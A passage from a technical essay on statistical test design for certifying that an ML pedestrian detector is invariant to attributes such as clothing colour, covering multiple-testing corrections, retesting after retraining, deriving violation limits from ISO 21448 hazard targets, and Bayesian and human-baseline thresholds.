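*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify, the music-streaming company, combines both kinds of claim in one decision. In the basic form of the rule, a change to the product has to improve at least one of several success measures without noticeably worsening any of several guardrail measures. Spotify divides the permitted error among the success measures, because any one of them can justify the change. It tests each guardrail at the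 full error level, because all of them have to pass.

### Certifying attributes one by one

The manufacturer may instead want to publish a list of the attributes to which the detector is invariant, even if others failed. Each entry is then a separate claim. If all 50 attributes have violation rates just above 1%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing a 299-pair plan. The list would contain about 2.5 false entries on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false entry would be about 92%.

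To limit that chance to 5%, Bonferroni's method permits each test an error of 0.1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/50 = 0.001, so *n* = 688.

Each attribute therefore needs 688 clean pairs instead of 299, or 34,400 in total instead of 14,950. If the tests are independent, Šidák's correction allows a slightly larger error of 1 − 0.95^(1/50) for each test, but this only reduces the number of pairs per attribute to 685. Similarly, if the tester calculates a 99.9% upper bound for each attribute, all 50 bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

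The manufacturer also needs this correction when it tests all 50 attributes but reports only those that passed. If three pass and the report leaves out the 47 failures, readers can't see that the three passes may be luck.

A tester can certify attributes with 299 pairs each by testing them in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. A false certificate is then possible only if the first bad attribute passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. An early failure leaves all the later attributes uncertified, so the tester should put the most important ones first.

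### How often a good detector passes

The intersection-union argument limits false acceptance but not false rejection. With the 299-pair plan, an attribute with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. If all 50 attributes have that rate and the tests are independent, the probability that they all pass is

0.999^(50 × 299) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 in 10 million. In 14,950 pairs, this good detector will produce about 15 violations on average, and the plans permit none.

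The problem appears with far fewer tests. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that ten independent guardrails with 80% power each will all pass less than 11% of the time. They propose dividing the permitted chance of false rejection among the tests. If the detector should have a 90% chance of passing on all 50 attributes, it may fail on each one at most 10%/50 = 0.2% of the time. The next table extends the earlier plans that permit violations, again assuming a true violation rate of 0.1% for every attribute.

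| Violations allowed per attribute | Pairs per attribute | One attribute passes | All 50 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 628 | 97.4% | 27% |
| 3 | 773 | 99.2% | 67% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.75% | 88% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.92% | 96% |

Allowing five violations takes 52,450 pairs in total, 3.5 times as many as the zero-failure plans, but makes the test usable. If the true rates are 0.5% instead of 0.1%, each attribute needs more than 5,500 pairs.

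The tester can use fewer photographs by making all 50 edits to each one. If violations for different attributes tend to occur in the same difficult photographs, the joint chance of passing is higher than in the table. For the zero-failure plans it could reach 74%, but only if all 50 tests always passed or failed together. The guarantee against false release holds whether or not the violations overlap.

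### Pooled tests and hierarchical models

The tester can also combine the attributes in one test, by picking one of the 50 at random for each photograph and checking whether the average violation rate is below 1%. This takes only 299 clean pairs in total. But the average can be below 1% even when one attribute has a high violation rate. If clothing colour causes a violation in 25% of its pairs and the other attributes never do, the average is 0.5%.

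To rule out a rate above 1% for any single attribute, the tester has to show that the average rate across all 50 attributes is below 1%/50 = 0.02%. This takes 14,978 clean pairs, slightly more than the 14,950 needed for 50 separate plans. Pooling therefore saves nothing with a zero-failure plan if the claim covers every attribute.

Pooling the p-values is more useful to an auditor who wants to show that the detector relies on at least one of the attributes. Fisher's method, one of several that Hemerik describes, adds up −2 ln(*p*) over all the tests. If all 50 p-values were 0.2, no attribute would be significant on its own, but the sum would be 161, above the 5% cut-off of 124. The result doesn't show which attributes are responsible. The method also gives too many false alarms if the tests are positively correlated, as they may be when they share photographs.

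A *hierarchical model* treats the 50 violation rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the data. If an attribute has one violation in 300 pairs, the model estimates a rate between 0.33% and the group average. When the attributes are similar, this gives more accurate estimates with fewer pairs.

The results depend heavily on that similarity. Suppose the fitted distribution is exponential with an average of 0.1%. Under this model, the chance that a new attribute's rate exceeds 1% is below 1 in 20,000, so a tester relying on it would certify a 51st attribute without testing it. If that attribute is whether the pedestrian uses a wheelchair, which changes the person's whole outline, the other 50 results are poor evidence. A tester can reasonably use such a model to decide which attributes need more pairs, but should certify each attribute on its own data.

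### Combinations of attributes

Attributes that are harmless when changed separately can cause a violation when changed together. A red coat might lower a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.82 and an umbrella from 0.90 to 0.83, both within the tolerance of 0.1, while the same person with both scores 0.45. Fifty attributes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and about 10¹⁵ combinations in all if each attribute is either changed or unchanged.

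Correcting for multiple tests only modestly increases the number of pairs needed per test, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Certifying 50 single attributes takes 688 clean pairs for each attribute, while certifying all 1,225 two-attribute combinations separately takes 1,006 for each combination, or over 1.2 million pairs in total.

The tester can do less work by changing each attribute in each photograph with a probability of one half. If none of 299 such pairs shows a violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these random mixtures cause one. Any two attributes change together in about a quarter of the pairs, so the test would almost certainly reveal two attributes that always cause a violation together. Even for six attributes, which all change together in one pair out of 64, the chance of missing such a combination is below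 1%. But a combination of two that causes violations in only 2% of photographs would raise the overall rate by 0.5 percentage points and could go unnoticed.

The random combinations of attributes also have to resemble what the detector will encounter. On real streets, umbrellas appear with hoods and wet roads, but random changes can pair them with sunglasses. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their software sometimes generated unlikely combinations, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

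A tester who only wants to find faults can choose the combinations systematically. Nine well-chosen versions of a photograph are enough to test every pair of the 50 attributes in all four arrangements (both changed, neither changed, only the first changed, only the second changed). Testing these versions doesn't measure a violation rate, because each arrangement may occur only once or twice per photograph.

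Varying attributes together can also help to explain an effect. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, either because they knew another language or because the model associated Spanish with an ethnic group. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore compared four languages, using four other models and 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but none of the effects survived the correction for multiple tests. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a firmer answer would require varying the language together with the applicant's nationality or first name.

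### Testing again after a failure

After a developer retrains a detector on its failures, the new version needs a fresh sample of pairs, because results on the old ones can be misleading. Suppose the detector has a violation rate of 3% and the test finds nine violations in 299 pairs. The developer adds those nine to the training data, and the new version passes all 299 pairs, although its rate on other images has fallen only to 2.9%. On a fresh sample of 299 pairs, this version would have about a 0.02% chance of passing.

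Even with fresh samples, the chances of false acceptance add up, because the developer can keep trying until a version passes and is released. If every version has a rate just above 1% and gets a new 299-pair test, the chance that at least one of the first 14 passes is about 50%. The tester can keep the total chance of false acceptance from exceeding 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 clean pairs, and each later attempt needs about 69 more than the one before.

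An independent assessor who keeps the test images secret can use them more than once. If the developer learns only that a version failed, the next version can't depend on any other detail of the test images. The versions are then in effect fixed in advance, so Bonferroni's method applies. For ten attempts, the assessor needs 528 clean pairs per attribute and can reuse them each time.

Reusing the same images requires more pairs when the developer gets more feedback. If the assessor also names one failing attribute after each attempt, the next version can depend on which of the 50 attributes was named. Three attempts could then involve any of 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 versions, and the assessor needs 1,079 clean pairs per attribute. If the developer sees the failed images, they could respond in far too many ways for this kind of correction to work, so the assessor needs new images.

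Retraining can also change how the network responds to attributes that had already passed, so even if only clothing colour failed, the developer has to test all 50 attributes again.

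## Deriving the permitted violation rate from a hazard target

So far, the pedestrian detector's violation limit of 1% has been an assumption. A developer can instead derive the limit by starting from an acceptable injury rate and working back to the share of counterfactual pairs that may be violations. Most of the inputs to this calculation come from outside the invariance test, and an error in any of them changes the limit proportionally.

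### Acceptance criteria and validation targets in ISO 21448

For cars, the main standard on this subject is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance. A detector that misses people in red coats falls under this standard because no part of it has broken.

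The standard distinguishes an *acceptance criterion*, which states how much risk is reasonable, from a *validation target*, a value the developer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. An acceptance criterion could be a maximum rate of injuries per hour. The validation target is then the amount of testing needed, in hours or representative miles, according to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022). For the clothing test, the target could be a number of pairs tested without a violation.

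Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason and can cause a rear-end collision. The acceptance criterion is that this must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions and can add a safety factor. The test car then has to cover a distance of

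−ln *α* / *A*

without braking for no reason, where *A* is the accepted rate and *α* the permitted chance of false acceptance. This is the zero-failure formula for a continuous distance instead of separate pairs.

ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level, so a developer who follows it still has to justify one. The standard's example uses 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues, and raising this to 99% multiplies the required test distance by more than four. At 67%, the clothing test would need 111 clean pairs instead of 299.

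Suppose the hazard target for the invented car is one injury in 10 million hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without an injury, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving. The standard therefore allows developers to break down the acceptance criterion. One annex multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that it happens in a situation where it can do harm, that nobody brings the situation under control, and that the injury is severe enough to count.

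Another annex splits the rate of the hazardous behaviour itself into the rate of triggering situations and the probability that the system fails in one. For example, a car can fail to detect a pedestrian only if one is there. This idea comes from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), which uses an automated brake to show how separate studies of the perception system and of its surroundings can prove or disprove the safety of the whole vehicle.

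### From a violation to an injury

A violation rate is a share of pairs and has no unit of time. Most violations wouldn't injure anyone. If the tolerance applies to scores, a pair can violate it even if the car brakes for both coats. A real pedestrian wears only one of the two coats, and it may be the one the detector handles well. The car also receives many images of each pedestrian, and it may have a radar or an attentive driver.

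The developer can account for all of this by multiplying five factors:

hazard rate = *E* × *p* × *M* × *S* × *H*.

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Encounters per hour in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts | 0.02 |
| *p* | Violation rate | to be derived |
| *M* | Chance that a violation makes the detector miss the pedestrian for the whole encounter | 0.1 |
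| *S* | Chance that the other safeguards fail as well | 0.01 |
| *H* | Chance that the pedestrian is then injured | 0.5 |

With a target of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, the permitted violation rate is

*p* = 10⁻⁷ / (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁵ = 1%.

This is the limit that the 299-pair plan tests. If the developer has no evidence that the other safeguards work, *S* has to be 1. The limit then falls to 0.01%, and the test needs 29,956 pairs. The size of the test therefore depends heavily on *S*, which describes radars and drivers and which no invariance test of the camera can measure.

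The limit also depends on the tolerance, so a developer can't derive it for one tolerance and use it with another. Suppose 40% of violations cross the decision threshold, the person is wearing the worse coat in half of those cases, and half of the resulting misses last for the whole encounter. Multiplying these gives 0.1 for *M*. If the tester counts only flips as violations, the 40% becomes 100%, *M* rises to 0.25, and the limit falls to 0.4%, which takes 748 clean pairs to demonstrate.

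The calculation covers only injuries that result from the detector's reliance on clothing colour. Cases where the detector misses a pedestrian in both coats need a separate limit and share of the hazard target.

### Dividing the limit among 50 attributes

A limit of 1% for clothing colour uses up the whole hazard target, leaving nothing for the other 49 attributes. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out a similar gap in the standard's first annex. Several hazardous behaviours can usually lead to the same harm, but the annex's formula includes only one. The paper proposes calculating the probability of harm for every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event, and adding the results. As with Bonferroni's method, the sum is never too low, provided the list of combinations is complete.

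If all 50 attributes have the same values for the other factors, an equal split permits each a violation rate of 0.02%. A zero-failure plan then needs 14,978 pairs per attribute, or 748,900 in total. However, the hazard rate here depends only on the sum of the 50 violation rates, so the tester can use the pooled test described earlier instead of testing each attribute separately. If none of its 14,978 pairs shows a violation, the average violation rate is below 0.02% with 95% confidence, and the sum is below 1%.

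A developer who needs a separate result for each attribute can also divide the limit unequally. Equal shares minimize the total number of pairs, but pairs for some attributes cost more than others. If pairs for one attribute cost four times as much as pairs for the rest, giving that attribute twice the share of each other attribute minimizes the total cost.

Permitting a higher violation rate for an attribute because it matters less often is more questionable. If wheelchair users account for one encounter in 100, the same share of the hazard target would permit a violation rate of 2% for them instead of 0.02%. The total number of injuries would stay within the target, but each wheelchair user would face a risk 100 times higher in every encounter. ISO 21448, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, requires that the residual risk be below the acceptance criteria and also that no known scenario could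 create an unreasonable risk "for specific road users". The developer therefore needs a maximum violation rate for each group as well as an overall limit.

### Frames and sensors that fail together

The factors can be multiplied only if each is estimated for the cases that remain after the earlier factors are applied. Putze and colleagues also criticise the standard's annex on this point. For example, it uses the probability of a severe injury given that nobody controls the situation, although this probability also depends on the situation and on what the car did wrong. For the detector, *M* and *S* are the factors most likely to be estimated without accounting for the earlier ones.

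Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car takes five images of the pedestrian before it is too late to brake. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss all five in one encounter out of 100,000. But the cause of a miss, such as a red coat against a brick wall, is usually still present in the next image. If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of missing all five is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%.

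In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) account for dependence between successive errors by counting runs of errors. The rate of runs with at least *j* errors is the rate of runs with at least *j* − 1 errors multiplied by the probability that such a run continues. They note that gusts of rain or a low sun can disturb a sensor for several seconds, and that driver assistance systems typically react only to information that stays consistent over several measurements. A single error is therefore often harmless, but persistent errors are much more common than they would be if errors were independent.

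The tester can estimate *M* by recolouring coats in short video clips instead of single images. The tester can also leave *M* out and count a clip as a failure only if the detector misses the pedestrian for the whole clip in the coat actually worn, but detects them at some point in the other coat. The limit for such failures is 1% × 0.1 = 0.1%, which requires 2,995 clips without a failure. This is ten times as many tests as before, but the developer doesn't have to defend a separate estimate of *M*.

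For *S*, the main danger is that the safeguards fail in the same encounters as the camera. Berk and colleagues calculated how much this matters for three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, with a target of one error in 10 million hours. They wanted a 95% probability that the target is met after a test without errors. The required test length depends on the correlation between the sensors' errors:

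| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 0.0001 | about 5,900 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 19.2 million |

When errors are rare, this correlation is almost the same as the probability that a second sensor fails when the first one does. To use the middle row, the developer has to show that the second sensor fails in at most one out of 10,000 of the first sensor's errors. By the zero-failure formula, this takes about 30,000 errors in which the second sensor worked. At the error rate that the middle row permits, about one in 3,100 hours per sensor, three sensors would take roughly 30 million hours to produce that many errors, which is longer than testing a single sensor for the full 19.2 million hours. Berk and colleagues also expect that proving a low correlation will require a lot of extra driving. They add that real systems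 combine sensor data in more complicated ways than a majority vote.

A coat's colour doesn't affect radar, but a laser scanner may have trouble with dark fabric that reflects little light, and a driver may overlook the same coat at dusk. Suppose the invented car's safeguards fail in 1% of all encounters but in 20% of those where the coat's colour makes the camera fail. Then *S* is 0.2, the violation limit falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the plan needs 5,990 pairs.

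To support a value of 1%, the tester has to examine the safeguards in encounters where the detector has already failed. These are rare on the road, but the tester can find them by searching recorded images and then stage them on a test track. If the safeguards work in all 299 staged encounters, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that they fail in fewer than 1% of such cases. The tester can search for failures here because *S* describes only what happens after a failure, although the same search would bias an estimate of *p*. The staged encounters still have to resemble the failures that would occur in traffic, including the light and the weather.

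### How often the encounters happen

The developer can estimate *E* from driving data. If a car has 100 relevant encounters in 5,000 hours, the estimate is 0.02 per hour and the upper 95% confidence bound is about 0.024. Using the bound instead of the estimate lowers the violation limit only from 1% to about 0.85%.

Where the system is used can have a much larger effect. A taxi company that runs the same detector in city centres might have 0.2 relevant encounters per hour, and its limit would be 0.1%. Putze and colleagues point out that exposure can also depend on the automated system's own decisions. For example, a car that tends to choose motorway routes will meet more trucks. They therefore reject the standard's simplifying assumption that the developer already knows such probabilities from field data, and ask for either evidence from the system itself or a justification for using other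 data.

Averages can also hide a dependence between the factors. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one encounter in six happens at dusk and that the violation rate is 5% at dusk and 0.2% in daylight, or 1% overall. The other safeguards fail in 4% of cases at dusk and 0.4% in daylight, which is also 1% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The correct average of the products is

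(5/6) × 0.002 × 0.004 + (1/6) × 0.05 × 0.04 ≈ 0.00034.

The car therefore causes 3.4 times as many injuries as the target permits, although both averages match their intended values. To avoid this error, the developer has to calculate the hazard rate for each condition and add the results.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) similarly recommends breaking the overall acceptance criteria down into validation targets for each class of scenario. This requires a way to check whether results carry over between classes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanner, reviews earlier work on deriving such targets and finds that none of it examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

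Berk and colleagues divide the test hours in proportion to the weather. In their example, it snows 5% of the time, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours have to be in snow. This gives a correct average error rate, but it doesn't show that the rate in snow meets the target.

For a test with images, the developer needs to know how common each combination of conditions is. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose listing the properties that can occur, such as a person's age and height, and modelling how often they occur together. They tested this on a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%. When they selected all combinations of attributes equally often, the accuracy they measured differed significantly from that figure. It was closer when they used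 a realistic frequency for each attribute, and closer still when they also modelled the dependencies between attributes.

This experiment has limited bearing on real traffic because the test images came from the network's training data. Agreement with the developer's figure shows that the model reproduces the mix of images in that data set. To use such a model for *E*, a developer has to compare it with observations from the streets where the car will drive.

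### Confidence in the whole chain

A test that bounds *p* with 95% confidence doesn't bound the hazard rate with 95% confidence if the other four factors are also uncertain. ISO 21448 divides the permitted error among the factors, an approach it took from Vaicenavicius and colleagues. If the upper bounds on two factors have error probabilities *α*₁ and *α*₂, the product of the bounds is an upper bound on the product of the factors with confidence of at least 1 − (*α*₁ + *α*₂). This holds even if the bounds don't come from independent data.

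With five factors, the developer can allow each an error of 1% and calculate a 99% upper bound for it. Suppose the bounds are 0.025 encounters per hour for *E*, 0.15 for *M*, 0.02 for *S* and 0.6 for *H*. The violation limit is then

10⁻⁷ / (0.025 × 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 0.22%.

Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 2,070 clean pairs, nearly seven times as many as the original plan. The increase is partly due to the method, which assumes that every factor is at its upper bound at once. A simulation that draws each factor from a probability distribution would usually give a higher limit, but its result depends on the distributions the developer picks.

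If there is little evidence for a factor, assuming the worst can be cheaper than gathering more evidence. Setting *H* to 1 instead of 0.5 halves the violation limit to 0.5% and requires 598 pairs, which may well cost less than a study of injuries. But assuming the worst for *S* makes the test a hundred times larger.

Developers may also want to reuse data from earlier vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues discuss this for an emergency braking system that sometimes predicts a collision by mistake but brakes in only some of those cases. False predictions are more common than false braking, so they are easier to count, but the developer also needs to know how often a false prediction leads to braking. Recordings from an older vehicle could provide that rate. But if the new system produces a different mix of false predictions on the old recordings than on the road, the estimate may be biased.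 A value of *M* from an earlier version of the pedestrian detector may be biased in the same way.

They note that the standard's breakdown into exposure, controllability and severity doesn't include confidence levels. They consider this acceptable in some cases, because many established benchmarks don't have confidence bounds either, but say that including them would strengthen the argument.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit into such a calculation. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) argue that developers can measure a failure probability directly only in trivial cases, and need to combine four kinds of evidence. Test results estimate the remaining failure rate, and further tests check for known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input. The other two kinds show that measures taken during development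 were effective, for example that the training data cover the relevant situations, and that safeguards during operation catch the remaining errors.

An invariance test mainly looks for a known weakness, but combined with the other factors it also helps estimate the failure rate. Evidence about safeguards during operation supports the value of *S*. In the chapter's example criterion for pedestrian detection, the detector must make a correct and sufficiently confident detection for 95% of all inputs, and the remaining errors must be spread equally across all scenarios. This is meant to make it unlikely enough that the detector and the system that combines its output with other sensors both miss a pedestrian. But the chapter doesn't derive the 95% from an injury rate. It arranges the evidence in a tree of claims and leaves how to weigh numerical against qualitative evidence to future research.

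Aircraft developers have more experience with numerical targets. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that they divide an aircraft's safety objectives among its functions and components, but that in conventional systems they have applied the numbers only to hardware. The paper presents an initial method for translating these objectives into performance requirements for a machine-learnt component, and says regulators will probably require such a step.

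### Very low rates and evidence from before the test

In aviation, the rate of catastrophic failures has to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing therefore cannot establish such rates for software. They also rejected running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, which is just as hard to show.

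Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, showing that a test without failures proves little when there is no other evidence. If all failure rates are equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the tester can expect about 10,000 more, far fewer than 10 million.

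The clothing test partly avoids this problem because a 1% violation rate is easy to test. But the argument still requires values for the other factors, and Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies directly to *S*.

What a passed test proves also depends on how good the system was likely to be beforehand. Berk and colleagues give an example in which 20% of all systems that go into testing meet the target. A system that meets it passes half the time, and one that narrowly misses it passes 5% of the time. The share of bad systems among those that pass is then

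(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%.

The test has a 5% chance of accepting each bad system, as designed, but nearly a third of the approved systems are bad.

A Bayesian analysis takes this into account by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. The prior is hard to justify. Berk and colleagues calculated 19.2 million hours using a common choice, Jeffreys' prior, which gives slightly more weight to low rates. A prior that gives all rates equal weight leads to 30 million hours, the same as the zero-failure formula. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, but choosing Jeffreys' prior reduces the required driving by more than a third. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that using Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify a shorter test, and recommend the second prior until there is an accepted method for including other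 knowledge.

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011. The assessor provides a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the violation rate is at most 0.1%", instead of a whole prior distribution. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement.

Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence that the violation rate is at most *ε*, and let *L* be the violation limit, which is higher than *ε*. The least favourable prior puts a probability of *θ* exactly on *ε* and the rest just above *L*, because a detector just above the limit is the bad detector most likely to pass. After *n* clean pairs,

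P(*p* ≤ *L*) ≥ *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ].

The next table shows how much testing is needed to reach a probability of 95%. In each case, the prior statement is about a rate one tenth of the limit.

| Prior confidence *θ* | Clean pairs for a limit of 1% | Failure-free hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 33 million |
| 80% | 173 | 17 million |
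| 90% | 83 | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 22 | 2.1 million |

For the clothing test, good prior evidence can make most of the pairs unnecessary. For the hourly target, even an assessor who starts out 94% confident needs over 2 million hours of testing. A more realistic test of 100,000 hours would raise a prior confidence of 90% only to about 90.1%. Nearly all of the confidence in a very low failure rate therefore has to come from evidence other than the test, so the method doesn't refute Butler and Finelli's objection.

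That evidence also has to support a rate clearly below the limit. If the limit is 1% and the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the violation rate is at most 1%, no number of clean pairs raises the guaranteed probability above 90%. In the least favourable case, a detector that meets the limit has a rate of exactly 1% and one that exceeds it has a rate just above 1%, so the test results can't distinguish them.

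This simple version also fails after a single violation, because the guaranteed probability falls to zero. The prior statement allows for a good detector that never causes violations, and in that case any violation must come from a bad one. To keep the probability above zero, the assessor has to add a second prior statement, such as the lowest violation rate that is realistic for any detector.

The prior confidence could come from tests of an earlier version, or from knowing that the developer trained the detector on images with coats of many colours. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour substantially, so results from the earlier version may no longer apply. An assessor who was 90% confident in the previous version of the detector would need a separate reason to be as confident in a retrained one.

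## Thresholds taken from human performance, reference behaviour and standards

To derive a violation limit from a hazard target, a developer needs figures for the encounter rate, the other safeguards and the chance of injury. A developer who lacks these figures, for example because the vehicle is new, can instead take a threshold from human performance on the same task, an earlier version of the network, or a standard.

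### Which changes people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that a change to an image shouldn't affect a network's decision if it doesn't affect a person's. To find out which changes people tolerate, they ran an experiment with about 2,000 participants on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. To keep the comparison with a network fair, participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then decided whether it showed a car.

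The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers altered them in eight ways. For each alteration, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, which gave 80,000 answers in total. They repeated four of the alterations with CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller, blurrier images.

The settings of an alteration are a poor measure of its severity. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting washes out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured *visual change* on a scale from 0 to 1:

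Δᵥ = 1 − VIF.

*Visual information fidelity* (VIF) measures how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered image. Δᵥ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image.

They then sorted the pairs by visual change, divided them into intervals, and looked for the point where people's answers became significantly worse. The changes up to that point form the *human-tolerated range*. The table shows where this range ends for ImageNet.

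| Alteration | Answers stay correct up to | Answers stay the same up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These values hardly depended on which images the researchers used, since random subsets containing 60% of the images gave similar curves. But the values don't carry over to other datasets. For frost, people's answers stayed correct up to 0.84 on ImageNet but only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10.

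The method relies on a difference test, so the range also depends on the number of answers. If people classify 95% of the original images correctly, a drop becomes significant at about 92% accuracy with 250 answers in an interval, but only at about 88% with 50 answers. A smaller experiment would therefore produce a wider range for people and a stricter requirement for the network.

### Checking a network within the human range

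Hu and colleagues define two requirements. *Correctness preservation* requires the network to be at least as accurate on altered images within the range as on the originals. *Prediction preservation* requires it to keep the labels it gave the originals, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct ones. Comparing each original with itself would set a baseline of 100% agreement, which a real network may be unable to match, so Hu and colleagues instead take the baseline from the 5% of pairs with the least visual change. The network must keep at least as large a share of its labels over the whole range as it does for those pairs.

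The human data determine which pairs belong in the test, but the network's own performance determines how many violations are acceptable, so a bad network can pass. In one of the paper's examples, the image classifier ResNet50 classifies about one image in three correctly both before and after the brightness changes, and it satisfies correctness preservation.

For a full check of ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, the researchers drew 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 0.0045 lower on the noisy images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is

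0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

The requirement allows no loss, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction preservation, where the bound is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

### The problem with a margin of zero

This is a demonstration test, so the burden of proof is in the right place, but the margin is zero. Suppose a network is exactly as accurate on altered images as on the originals. It passes only if

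measured loss + 1.645 × SE ≤ 0,

where SE is the standard error of the measured loss. The network therefore has to look better on the altered images by at least 1.645 standard errors. When the true loss is zero, this happens by chance in 5% of tests, so the network fails 95% of the time. A larger test doesn't help, because the measured loss and the standard error shrink together. To pass reliably, the network has to be more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, or make no errors on either.

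In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) describe the same effect for software updates. With a margin of zero, a test of whether the new version is acceptable becomes a test of whether it is superior, which they say can be "overly strict".

The check of ResNet50 appears to be even stricter than this. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the standard deviation of 0.0061 measures variation between batches of 50 images. The average over 200 independent batches is about 14 times more precise (√200), which gives a standard error of about 0.0004 and an upper bound of about 0.0052. ResNet50 still fails with a margin of zero. With a margin of one percentage point, it would pass using this bound but fail using the published standard deviation. A network with no true loss would almost never pass the published check,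 because it would have to score better on the altered images by about 23 standard errors.

The failure of every network is therefore weak evidence that the networks cope badly with the alterations. Hu and colleagues find the result unsurprising because the training data didn't cover the range of alterations that humans tolerate, but the margin alone could explain most of the failures. The sizes of the losses are more informative. The best ImageNet network lost about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, while one CIFAR-10 network, RLAT, lost 8 points under changes in contrast. A tester who had fixed a margin of one point beforehand, as in an equivalence test, could have distinguished these two results.

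One of the paper's examples also looks like a mistake. It is a network that stays accurate under JPEG compression, ranking second of seven for correctness preservation, but seems to change many of its predictions, ranking last for prediction preservation. In the same table, RLAT's accuracy falls from 99.3% to 94.4%, so at least 4.8% of its labels must have changed, yet 97.7% are listed as unchanged. RLAT also ranks first for prediction preservation in the table, but the text places it at the bottom for JPEG compression. The two networks' results are probably swapped in the table, and if so, the example doesn't hold.

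### Graded comparisons and object detection

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the pass mark with a score. They used 14 alterations and 7,718 participants, who sorted pictures into 16 categories. For people and for each network, they plotted the share of correct or unchanged answers against visual change from 0 to 1. The score is

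1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under the people's curve).

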